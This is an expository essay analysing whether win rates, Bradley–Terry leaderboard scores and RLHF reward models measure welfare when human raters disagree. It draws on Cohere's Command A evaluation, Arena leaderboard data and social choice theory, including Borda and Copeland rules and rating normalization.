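# Are Win Rates a Defensible Welfare Measure When Raters Disagree?

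## From raters' choices to win rates and reward scores

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. Most prompts have no single correct response, since a cover letter or an explanation of a tax rule can be good in many ways. Developers therefore show a person two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The people who judge are called raters (also called annotators, users or voters in papers), and the share of comparisons that a model or a response wins is its win rate. Developers also train models on these judgements, usually through a second model that predicts what raters will like and gives each response a score, called the reward.

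Win rates and reward scores each pool many people's choices into one number. Pooling mostly removes error when the raters all want the same thing, but when they want different things, it also determines whose wishes count and how much. Welfare economics and social choice theory studied how to judge outcomes that are better for some people and worse for others long before language models existed. Whether a higher win rate means that people are better off depends on what the raters do and what happens to their choices afterwards.

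### One evaluation in detail

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for business customers, describes a typical human evaluation. The company's annotators wrote most of the prompts from scratch so that competitors' models would not already have trained on them. After filtering, about 800 remained: 350 general requests, 150 that need reasoning or mathematics, and 300 about code. For each prompt, an annotator reads one response from each of two competing models, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. The annotator first scores each response separately from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect) and can mark common kinds of failure. The annotator then compares the two responses by choosing one of five options: A is much better, A is slightly better, tie, B is slightly better, or B is much better. On average, about 65 annotators contribute to a full run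 of 800 samples.

Cohere turns the comparisons into a win rate with this formula:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

A model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses has a win rate of (40 + 10) / 100, or 50%. Counting a tie as half a win makes the two models' win rates add up to 100%, but it also gives the same 50% to a model that ties all 100 comparisons and a model that wins 50 and loses 50. Raters see no difference between the responses in the first case, but half of them may strongly dislike the model's response in the second.

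The strength of a preference is also lost at this stage. Cohere merges "much better" with "slightly better", and the separate 1-to-5 scores do not enter the win rate. A rater who found one response useless therefore counts as much as a rater who slightly preferred one response's formatting. Cohere checked a version that used all five options and found that the models came out in the same order, which is some evidence that strong preferences were not concentrated on one side. But this check covered only a handful of models, on prompts Cohere chose, with specially trained raters. Cohere kept the finer options because they help annotators feel confident in their ratings.

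On general prompts, Command A's win rate was 50.4% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, 47.2% against GPT-4.5 Preview and 68.8% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each win rate describes a pair of models, so a single figure for Command A has to be an average over opponents. That average depends on the comparison pool, meaning the set of opponents and how often each appears. With 350 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the general-prompt results against both OpenAI models are compatible with an even match, but Command A's 30.7% win rate against GPT-4.5 Preview on reasoning prompts is not.

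Developers also use win rates to guide training. In a last phase that Cohere calls polishing, the company alternated between training methods until human preference stopped improving. Polishing raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. A developer who trains this way has little reason to preserve qualities that the win rate leaves out.

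### A public leaderboard

Public leaderboards collect more judgments by doing without trained raters and fixed prompts. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, treats the two kinds of evaluation as complementary, with public arenas establishing a model's overall standing and developers' own comparisons isolating particular differences. The best-known arena for text opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper presenting the site, its founders Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", which is close to a claim about welfare.

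On Arena, a visitor types any prompt and gets responses from two anonymous models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote, and only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. Visitors can vote as often as they like. According to LMArena, they can also declare a tie or reject both responses as below their standards. On November 22, 2026, Arena's (2026) text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the next model. Command A, then about twenty months old, ranked 224th.

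Nobody outside the company can say how many people cast those nine million votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyzes Arena data, notes that the data do not identify voters and that one person may have cast several votes. It counts a tie as half a win, as Cohere does, and drops votes where the rater judged both responses bad. Dropping them is reasonable for ranking models, but the win rates then omit cases where both models failed the user.

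Arena also corrects the votes before ranking models. In May 2026, it began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons midway (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Voters in these chats favored the response on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them. It makes a similar adjustment, called style control, for length and formatting. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller arena that copies the method, the reason is that people prefer longer and more formatted answers. The correction for position is easy to defend, since a response is no more useful for being on the left. Style control is harder to defend because some readers may really be better served by a longer answer with headings, and subtracting that preference means deciding that it should not count.

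### From comparisons to scores

With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, far too many to compare each pair often. Arena instead estimates one score per model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one option beats another:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Ernst Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players build on it (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based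 Chatbots*). The formula doesn't allow for ties, so Chatbot Arena entered each tie as half a win and half a loss.

Leaderboards rescale the scores to make them easier to read. On the scale that *RSI Arena* uses, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 64% for the higher-scoring model, provided that both models write in the same style. A seven-point lead, which can be all that separates first place from second, corresponds to about 51%. Giving each model a single score is also a strong assumption. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 88% of the time, but real voters' choices may not fit that pattern. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) observes that the founders of Chatbot Arena assumed one score per model without testing this.

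A reward model applies the same formula to single responses. It is a neural network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and computes a score $r(x, y)$, so it can score responses that no rater has ever seen. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard recipe. For each comparison in which a rater preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the training procedure adds a penalty of

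$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

and adjusts the network to make the total small. The penalty is close to zero when the preferred response already scores much higher, and large when the order is wrong. Not all the comparisons come straight from people. Cohere trained its reward model first on about 4 million lower-quality samples, which an ensemble of other reward models had relabelled, and then on about 350,000 better ones.

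The reward model then takes the raters' place in training. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its usual objective is

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \times \text{drift}$$

where drift measures how far the model's responses have moved from those of the model at the start of this phase (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two), and λ sets the price of moving. When λ is low, small differences in reward have large effects, as Halpern and colleagues point out. In the ideal solution, with λ at 0.1, a response that scores 0.2 higher than another becomes about seven times as likely relative to it as it was before. A mistake on a leaderboard misleads whoever reads the leaderboard. A mistake in the reward changes the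 responses that every user gets.

### Noise and disagreement

Suppose 60% of votes favor response A over response B. Every rater might find A slightly better and pick it six times out of ten, or 60% of raters might always pick A while the other 40% always pick B. If each rater votes only once, both cases produce the same data.

Wavering within one person is noise. A common way to describe it gives each rater a utility for each response, that is, a number for how good the response is for that person, and lets the rater choose by a Bradley–Terry formula of their own:

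$$P(\text{rater picks } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)}}$$

The factor β is the rater's choice consistency, or how reliably they pick the response with the higher utility. If A is better for the rater by 0.4, they pick it 60% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 10. When β = 0, they pick each response half the time. Disagreement is a difference between people's utilities, and it remains however large β gets.

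Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat both noise and disagreement as hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. With noise, the hidden context is a random error in the rater's estimate of each response, and with disagreement, it is who the rater is. This lets them prove one theorem for both cases, that the fitted scores rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, but the two cases have different implications for welfare. If the 40% of votes against A were slips, giving everyone A serves everyone, and more votes will make that clearer. If those votes came from people who want B, giving everyone A leaves four people in ten with the response they would turn down every time, and more votes will only measure their share more precisely.

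As Halpern and colleagues put it, the usual methods treat raters as interchangeable and conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. This assumption has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree, and it also shapes how developers prepare the data. For comparisons of responses that use software tools, Cohere takes the majority vote of at least three annotators. The vote corrects the error if a dissenting annotator made a mistake, but if that annotator wanted something different, it removes their preference from the data, and the reward model cannot learn that anyone disagreed.

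The obvious way to tell the two apart is to ask the same rater the same question more than once. If raters repeat their own answers but contradict each other, they disagree. This test requires knowing who cast each vote, which the Arena data described above do not show. Arena can track its users, and it says it has used that ability since September 2025 to remove votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, on the ground that such votes are arbitrary. Some surely are, but a careful voter with rare tastes can also look anomalous, and a filter based on voting patterns has to separate such voters from arbitrary ones.

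### Utility and welfare

A welfare measure ranks outcomes by how well the people affected fare overall. The simplest is the utilitarian measure, average utility, which is the mean of people's utilities for a response. Some other measures give extra weight to the people who fare worst, and others count only how many people prefer one outcome to another. These measures require different amounts of information about each person.

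Utilities are ordinal when only their order means anything. If Dana likes A best, then B, then C, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2, 1. Utilities are cardinal when the relative sizes of the gaps between them also mean something. For example, cardinal utilities can show that moving from C to B helps Dana ten times as much as moving from B to A. Temperature works the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but a rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

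Cardinal utilities alone are not enough to compare one person's gain with another's, because each person's scale can have its own unit. The claim that Dana gains more from A than Eli loses is an interpersonal comparison. Neither Dana's choices nor Eli's can establish it, since each of them chooses by their own scale alone. Average utility requires such comparisons, but some economists have denied that they can have any factual basis.

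A vote between two responses is ordinal because it records only which one the rater preferred. The 1-to-5 scores that Cohere collects look more cardinal, but one rater's 4 may mean the same as another's 3. Adding up votes with equal weight avoids any explicit interpersonal comparison, but the sum still ranks responses for the whole group. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise show that when the hidden context is the rater's identity, preference learning acts as a social welfare functional, a method for building one utility function for society out of many individual ones. Developers who fit a reward model to many people's votes apply such a method, even if they didn't mean to choose one.

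### A running example

Siththaranjan and colleagues open their paper with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so after training the chatbot gives less Pell Grant information. Most users are marginally better off, but lower-income students, who rely on the chatbot to learn how they could afford college, lose a great deal.

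In the version used from here on, the chatbot can answer a question about applying by leaving out aid (Omit), mentioning it in a sentence (Brief) or explaining it properly (Full). The 80% share of high-income students is an illustrative figure from the original paper, and the utilities are invented.

| Students | Share | Omit | Brief | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
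| Low-income | 20% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

All six utilities are on the same scale, so the example assumes the cardinal information and interpersonal comparisons that real evaluations lack. High-income students like Omit best and Full least, but the two differ by only 0.05. Low-income students have the opposite order, with a gap of 0.80. They are a minority both in their preferences and in a social characteristic, family income. The contrast is deliberately stark, so it can show what a measure can miss but not how often real chatbots produce such a case. When students from the two groups compare Omit with Full, each casts one vote, which records neither their income nor the size of the gap.

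## What a win rate maximizes when raters differ

When every student in the running example compares Omit with Full once and makes no mistakes, Omit wins 80% of the comparisons. With two options and no mistakes, choosing the response with the higher win rate is the same as taking a majority vote, so how much each rater gains or loses doesn't affect the result. If Full were worth only 0.11 to low-income students instead of 0.90, they would still prefer it to Omit, and Omit would still win 80%. Mistakes complicate this, so the calculations below leave them out except where noted.

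A win rate gives each comparison equal weight, so a visitor who votes fifty times on Arena counts fifty times as much as one who votes once. It also averages over prompts, so Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat each vote as coming from a random user with a random task. A model that wins 60% of votes could be better for the same 60% of people on every prompt and worse for the other 40%, or it could be better for everyone on 60% of prompts.

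### The Borda score

With three or more responses, the Borda score averages over opponents. It is the chance that a random rater prefers the response to a random opponent from the comparison pool:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

Here $D(z)$ is response $z$'s share of the pool, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, counting a tie as half. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a related election method in the 18th century. On each ballot, a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below them, and the candidate with the most points wins.

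Suppose that Omit, Brief and Full each make up a third of the pool. Leaving out comparisons of a response with itself, the scores are:

| Response | Against Omit | Against Brief | Against Full | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit | – | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Brief | 20% | – | 80% | 50% |
| Full | 20% | 20% | – | 20% |

Omit comes first, although it has the lowest average utility (0.46, against about 0.58 for each of the others). Omit is the majority's favorite, but the response with the highest Borda score isn't always. Suppose 60% of raters like response X best, then Y, then Z, and the other 40% like Y best, then Z, then X. X beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins every head-to-head majority vote. But everyone prefers Y to Z, so Y's average win rate is (40% + 100%) / 2, or 70%, and X's is only 60%. A developer who picks the response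 with the highest average win rate would therefore pick Y, even though 60% of raters prefer X.

### Why Bradley–Terry scores give the same order

Leaderboards and reward models usually report a fitted Bradley–Terry score instead of an average win rate. When raters want different things, there may be no common underlying quality that makes some responses win more often, even though the formula seems to measure one. The fitted scores then rank responses by their Borda scores, as shown by the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues mentioned earlier. Halpern and colleagues trace the theorem's key equation to Zermelo and prove the theorem in two steps.

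With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the Bradley–Terry chance that $y$ beats $z$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$. Fitting the model to unlimited comparisons, with both responses drawn independently from the pool, means choosing the scores $r$ that minimize the average penalty

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score must leave the penalty unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. The score $r(y)$ appears in the comparisons that $y$ wins and in those that it loses. Collecting both kinds of terms gives

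$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\,\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big] = 0$$

This is the first-order condition. Dividing by $D(y)$ and moving the second term to the other side turns it into

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left side is the fitted model's predicted average win rate for $y$, and the right side is its true average win rate. The two must be equal for each response, even if the model's prediction for every pair is wrong. In the running example, the fitted scores are about 0.97 for Omit, 0 for Brief and −0.97 for Full. With these scores, the model predicts that Omit beats Brief 72.5% of the time and Full 87.5% of the time. The true rate is 80% in both cases, which is also the average of the two predictions.

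For the second step, define $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$, the average win rate the model predicts for a response with score $t$. Every term increases with $t$, so $f$ does too. By the first-order condition, $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$ for every response $y$. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. A response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, since $\sigma(0)$ is one half. With a uniform pool, these ties move all Borda scores towards 50% without changing their order (the figures in the table become 70%, 50% and 30%).

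### What the proof assumes

Because real votes are limited, the order of the fitted scores can be very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard in which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

A best fit with finite scores must also exist, and none does if one response wins all its comparisons, because raising that response's score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty for large scores, and show that with a uniform pool the order still follows the Borda scores.

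The first-order condition also assumes that each response's score can change while all the others stay fixed. That is realistic for a leaderboard, where each model has its own score. A reward model computes all its scores with one set of parameters, so raising the score of one response changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, the fitted reward can rank one response below another even though every rater prefers it. True Borda scores cannot produce this reversal, because a response that everyone prefers to another also beats the rest of the pool at least as often. The theorem does not show how common such reversals are in practice.

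Finally, all responses must face the same pool of opponents. Otherwise, $f$ would differ between responses and the second step would fail. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to pairs that are not independent draws from one pool. For leaderboards, this assumption is the least likely to hold, because they choose which pairs to show.

### Percentiles in place of utilities

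The Borda score can also be worked out one rater at a time. For each rater, find the share of the pool that they like less than the response, counting ties as half. This is the response's percentile for that rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score is the average of these percentiles over all raters:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over raters } i \text{ of } F_i(u_i(y))$$

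where $u_i(y)$ is the utility of the response for rater $i$ and $F_i$ turns that utility into a percentile. The proof only changes the order of averaging. The Borda score averages over both raters and opponents, and it makes no difference which comes first. Average utility has the same form with $u_i(y)$ in place of $F_i(u_i(y))$, so the whole difference between the two measures lies in replacing utilities with percentiles.

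In the running example, high-income students rank Omit first, Brief second and Full last, so their percentiles for the three responses are 100, 50 and 0 (again leaving out self-comparisons). Low-income students rank them in the opposite order, so their percentiles are 0, 50 and 100. A utility gap of 0.05 and a utility gap of 0.80 both become 100 percentile points. Every rater's percentiles average 50 over the pool, so raters who care more about everything have no more effect on the result.

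Converting utilities to percentiles shrinks extreme stakes the most. If a rater's utilities for the responses in the pool follow a bell curve, a response one standard deviation better than average is at the 84th percentile instead of the 50th. A second standard deviation adds only 14 points, and a third adds about two. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where this compression changes the winner even though majority votes and average utility favor the same response. Response A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest. B is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the other 10%, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and it wins both of its majority votes. But B has the highest Borda score, at 65% against 60% for A, because most of A's supporters get 3 from B instead of 10, and in percentiles this large loss counts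 only as a drop from first place to second.

Compression can be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A measure that ignores intensity also gives raters no advantage for exaggerating it. Raters can still gain influence by misreporting the order of their preferences, a well-known weakness of Borda's method. In the example with X, Y and Z, a third of X's supporters could bring X level with Y by voting for Z over Y, although they prefer Y to Z. A few more such votes would put X ahead. Hiding model names makes this harder to organize, but raters can still mark down a kind of response that they recognize as a rival to their favorite.

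### How the comparison pool changes the winner

The percentile gap between two responses depends on how much of the pool a rater places between them, so changing the pool can change how much a rater's preference counts even when the rater's utilities stay the same. The 40% of raters who rank Y, Z, X place Z between the other two, so their preference for Y over X counts for more as Z becomes more common in the pool. The 60% who rank X, Y, Z place Z below both, so a larger share for Z does not strengthen their preference for X over Y.

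The tipping point is easy to find. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the pool shares of the three responses, and count self-comparisons as ties. Then

$$\text{Borda}(X) = 0.5x + 0.6y + 0.6z$$

$$\text{Borda}(Y) = 0.4x + 0.5y + z$$

Y's lead over X is $0.4z - 0.1(x + y)$. Since $x + y = 1 - z$, this equals $0.5z - 0.1$, which is positive only when Z makes up more than a fifth of the pool. X wins if Z's share is 10%, and Y wins if it is 30%. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and Z is last or nearly last in each.

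Raw win rates also depend on the pool because a response is never compared with itself. Suppose X makes up 20% of the pool, Y 65% and Z 15%. X wins 60% of its comparisons. Y wins 66%, because it is never compared with the most common response, Y itself, and is often compared with the weak Z. The Bradley–Terry fit corrects for this difference and ranks X first, as the formula above requires when Z's share is below a fifth. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) also gives unequal opponents as a reason why Chatbot Arena does not simply average win rates. The fit evaluates all responses against the same pool, but it cannot determine what that pool should contain.

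### Near-duplicate responses

In training, raters usually compare responses sampled from a language model, and such models often write the same answer in many versions. Gölz and colleagues note that adding copies of a response has the same effect as raising its share of the pool. If the pool starts with one version each of X, Y and Z, adding three paraphrases, whether of X or of Y, would cut Z's share from a third to a sixth and move first place from Y to X.

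Exact copies are easy to merge, but paraphrases with a different length or order are not. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, who showed that standard Bradley–Terry fitting is sensitive to near-duplicates. Their method places responses in a space where similar ones are close together, and weights each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. Ten paraphrases then share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. The method multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses. If it also penalizes large scores, and raters' preferences differ only slightly between similar responses, adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the other scores.

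The repair removes an accident of sampling, but someone still has to choose the space in which similarity is measured. If the measure mostly reflects topic, a brief mention of financial aid and a full explanation may count as near-duplicates, even though they differ in utility by 0.10 for low-income students and by 0.03 for high-income ones. A measure based on tone would group the responses differently. The choice of measure changes how much weight each opponent gets, so it can change whose preferences prevail.

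### Uneven sampling on leaderboards

The operator of a leaderboard decides which models are compared with each other. Singh and colleagues measured how often models appeared in comparisons on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. They found that a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons on its busiest day, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing without notice, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

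If the Bradley–Terry formula described voters exactly, uneven sampling would make some scores less precise but would not shift them. When raters disagree in ways the formula doesn't capture, an ordinary fit gives more weight to the pairs that appear most often. Sargent and colleagues point out that different sampling policies can then produce different rankings from the same preferences, even with unlimited votes. Their remedy builds on inverse-probability weighting, which divides each vote's weight by the chance that the site would show that pair. A pair that appears a tenth as often as another gets ten times the weight per vote. On average, every pair of models then counts equally in the fit, which restores the condition of the Borda theorem, with a uniform pool of all the models in the ranking.

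Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of April 30, describes such a correction. Arena typically samples uniformly, with more comparisons for new or leading models, and says reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. This answers much of the objection to uneven sampling, but "unbiased" only means the estimate is right on average for a chosen target. If every model in the pool counts equally, a company with ten similar models has ten times the weight of a company with one. Arena may retire a model once a newer one in the same series exists, which limits this duplication but also changes the pool.

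Reweighting also can't help when two models were never compared, because there are no votes to reweight. Singh and colleagues simulated a model being retired while users' tasks were changing. Four models took part in 2,000 comparisons, at first mostly on one kind of task and later mostly on another. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first task but only a 20% chance on the second. When D was retired halfway through, its later wins were missing from the data, and the final ranking differed from the one with D still taking part. The win probabilities were invented, so the simulation shows that this error is possible but not how large it usually is. Users' prompts do change in practice, however. Russian prompts rose from 1% of Chatbot Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

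Singh and colleagues recommend showing uncertain pairs more often, which would use votes more efficiently than favoring large companies. Without reweighting, some pairs would still have more influence than others. Gölz and colleagues show that for some correlated choices of pairs, there is no limit to how much worse the top-ranked option's average utility can be than the best option's.

### A win rate against one fixed baseline

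Many reported win rates avoid these problems by using a single opponent. For example, how often other models are compared with each other can't affect Command A's 50.4% win rate against GPT-4o. Singh and colleagues used the same design to test whether training on arena data helps on arena prompts. They trained three versions of one model with 0%, 30% and 70% arena data and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts. GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the responses, and the win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%.

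A fixed baseline is a comparison pool with one member, so each rater's percentile can only be 0, 50 or 100. The win rate then measures how many raters prefer a response to the baseline, not how strongly they prefer it. With Full as the baseline in the running example, Omit and Brief both win 80% of comparisons, because high-income students prefer either of them to Full and low-income students prefer neither. Yet low-income students get 0.10 from Omit and 0.80 from Brief. Ranking responses by win rate against a fixed baseline can also reverse the result of a direct vote. Against Z, Y wins 100% of comparisons and X wins 60%, although most raters prefer X to Y. Two models' win rates against the same opponent are therefore weak evidence of which model people would choose in a direct comparison.

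### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Halpern and colleagues explain that developers change the voting rule when they keep only the majority's choice among several votes, as Cohere does for some of its data. If the label always matches the preference of most people, every comparison is won 100% to 0%, and a response's average win rate becomes the share of opponents it beats by majority. Ranking options this way is called the Copeland rule, and it always puts a Condorcet winner first, so X now beats Y whatever the comparison pool contains.

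In the running example, the order stays the same, but the scores change from 80%, 50% and 20% to 100%, 50% and 0%. A population in which every student has a high income would produce the same labels.

Real labels come from a few raters, so the result falls between the two rules. The chance that most of three random raters prefer X to Y is 64.8%, compared with 60% for one rater and 68.3% for five. Everyone still prefers Y to Z. With a uniform pool and three raters per comparison, Y still has a higher win rate than X, 67.6% to 64.8%. With five raters, X leads by 68.3% to 65.9%. The number of raters per comparison, which looks like a quality-control setting, therefore determines which response wins in this example.

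Developers can choose between these rules after collecting the data, since both can be computed from the share of raters who prefer each response in each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give points for each place in a rater's ranking, only Borda's and its rescaled versions can be computed from these shares alone. Plurality voting, which counts how many raters like each response best, therefore needs more data.

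### How training magnifies the scores

The ideal solution of the training objective from the previous section multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, where λ is the weight on the drift penalty. Responses with higher Borda scores therefore have their probabilities multiplied by a larger factor.

Suppose the chatbot at first writes Omit, Brief and Full equally often, and training uses the fitted scores of 0.97, 0 and −0.97. With λ at 1, it ends up writing Omit 66% of the time, Brief 25% and Full 9%. With λ at 0.1, it writes Omit more than 99.99% of the time, so almost none of the one in five students who prefer Full will see it. If only 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, its fitted score is just 0.04 higher, but with λ at 0.01 training still raises its share from 50% to 98%. As λ approaches zero, the share of the response with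 the highest Borda score approaches 100%, however small its lead.

The drift penalty can also make the choice of pool more damaging. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, in which almost all comparisons involve C but the model hardly ever writes C before training. A large majority likes C best, gets a little from A and gets nothing from B, while a tiny minority values only B. A and B nearly always lose to C, so their scores depend on the few comparisons they win. B gets slightly more wins from the minority's votes than A gets from the majority's occasional mistakes. The drift penalty keeps C rare, so training moves almost all the probability to B, which scores higher than A but is worthless to nearly everyone.

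## What an average of ratings or rewards maximizes

An average reward may measure how much better one response is than another, which a win rate does not. Whether it does depends on what the developer averaged, because the term is used for three different quantities.

- The mean rating is the average of the numbers that raters gave a response, such as the 1-to-5 scores from Cohere's annotators.
- The mean personal reward is an average over people too, but it starts from a reward estimated separately for each rater, or for each group of like-minded raters.
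- The mean pooled reward comes from one reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons at once, and it averages over prompts instead of people. RLHF maximizes this quantity, minus the drift penalty.

The mean rating and the mean personal reward can approximate average utility if raters' scales are comparable. In the running example, both means would then be 0.584 for Brief, 0.58 for Full and 0.46 for Omit. The pooled reward, however, follows the Borda order, which puts Omit first and Full last. Averaging it over prompts cannot correct this order, because the fit has already combined the raters' data.

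It also gives some prompts more weight than others. When raters compare just two responses to a prompt, the fitted gap between them is the logarithm of the odds of winning. If 99% of raters prefer one response for its slightly tidier formatting, the gap is 4.6. If 80% prefer Omit to Full, it is 1.4, so the formatting question counts more than three times as much as the question about aid. If raters split evenly on a prompt, the gap is zero and the prompt gets no weight, however much they care about it.

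The pooled and personal averages can also differ on real preferences. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated a reward for each of the four answers separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, assuming that people choose answers with higher rewards more often. The average of these rewards, weighted by group size, put "not at all likely" first. The Borda score put the neighboring answer first, although each group ranked it only second or third. The researchers picked this question as an illustration, and a survey answer doesn't benefit anyone, so the example shows that the two rankings can differ but not how much harm the difference does.

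### Why least-squares fitting gives the mean

A developer with numerical ratings can train a reward model on them directly. The usual penalty is the squared difference between the model's score and each rating. If $r$ is the score for response $y$, $u_i(y)$ is rater $i$'s rating and $\bar u(y)$ is the mean rating, the average penalty splits into two parts:

$$\text{average of } (r - u_i(y))^2 = (r - \bar u(y))^2 + \text{variance of the ratings}$$

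The variance does not depend on $r$, so the penalty is smallest when $r$ equals the mean. For Omit, the penalty is $0.8(r-0.55)^2 + 0.2(r-0.10)^2$, which is smallest at 0.46, a rating that no student would give. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the mean minimizes the penalty when each response has its own free score. They conclude that in their Pell Grant example, a model trained on ratings would favor giving the information.

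This result depends on squaring the differences. If the penalty were the absolute difference, the best score would be the median rating instead of the mean. High-income students make up 80% of raters, so the medians are their ratings, and Omit comes first again. Developers sometimes choose absolute differences to make a fit less sensitive to outliers, but here the outliers are the students with the most to lose.

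### How raters use a scale

Averaging ratings also assumes that raters use the scale in the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and coloration. They first studied reference paintings for each score level and could look at them again at any time. Even so, the experts' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

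Some of this variation may come from the paintings, because each of the three five-expert panels rated a different set of 50, and some may be real disagreement about quality. But the experts had written criteria, so ordinary users rating chatbots are unlikely to be more uniform. Zhao and colleagues also had the same experts compare pairs of paintings. All five agreed on 42.4% of the pairs, against 28.7% when the researchers derived the same comparisons from the ratings. Comparisons thus ranked the paintings more consistently, but they don't show how much better one painting is than another.

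Suppose students use the rating scale differently, so that each student's rating is their utility times a multiplier, plus a constant. The constant reflects how lenient or severe the rater is. It doesn't affect the ranking if every student rates all three responses, because it shifts all three equally, but it distorts the averages if lenient raters see different responses from severe ones. The multiplier determines how widely a rater spreads their ratings, and it can change the winner even when everyone rates everything. Brief leads Full by only 0.004, so Full wins if low-income students spread their ratings just over 20% more widely than high-income students do. Omit wins if high-income students spread theirs about nine times as widely as low-income students.

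Better instructions could reduce these differences, but even if raters applied the same standard of quality, their ratings would not measure benefit on a common scale. A high-income student might give Full a 5 because it explains aid well, even though the student has no use for the explanation.

### Normalization

A common remedy is to normalize each rater's scores before averaging. One method rescales them so that the rater's lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Another, standardizing, subtracts the rater's mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Both put Omit first in the running example:

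| Method | Omit | Brief | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.46 | 0.584 | 0.58 |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.655 | 0.20 |
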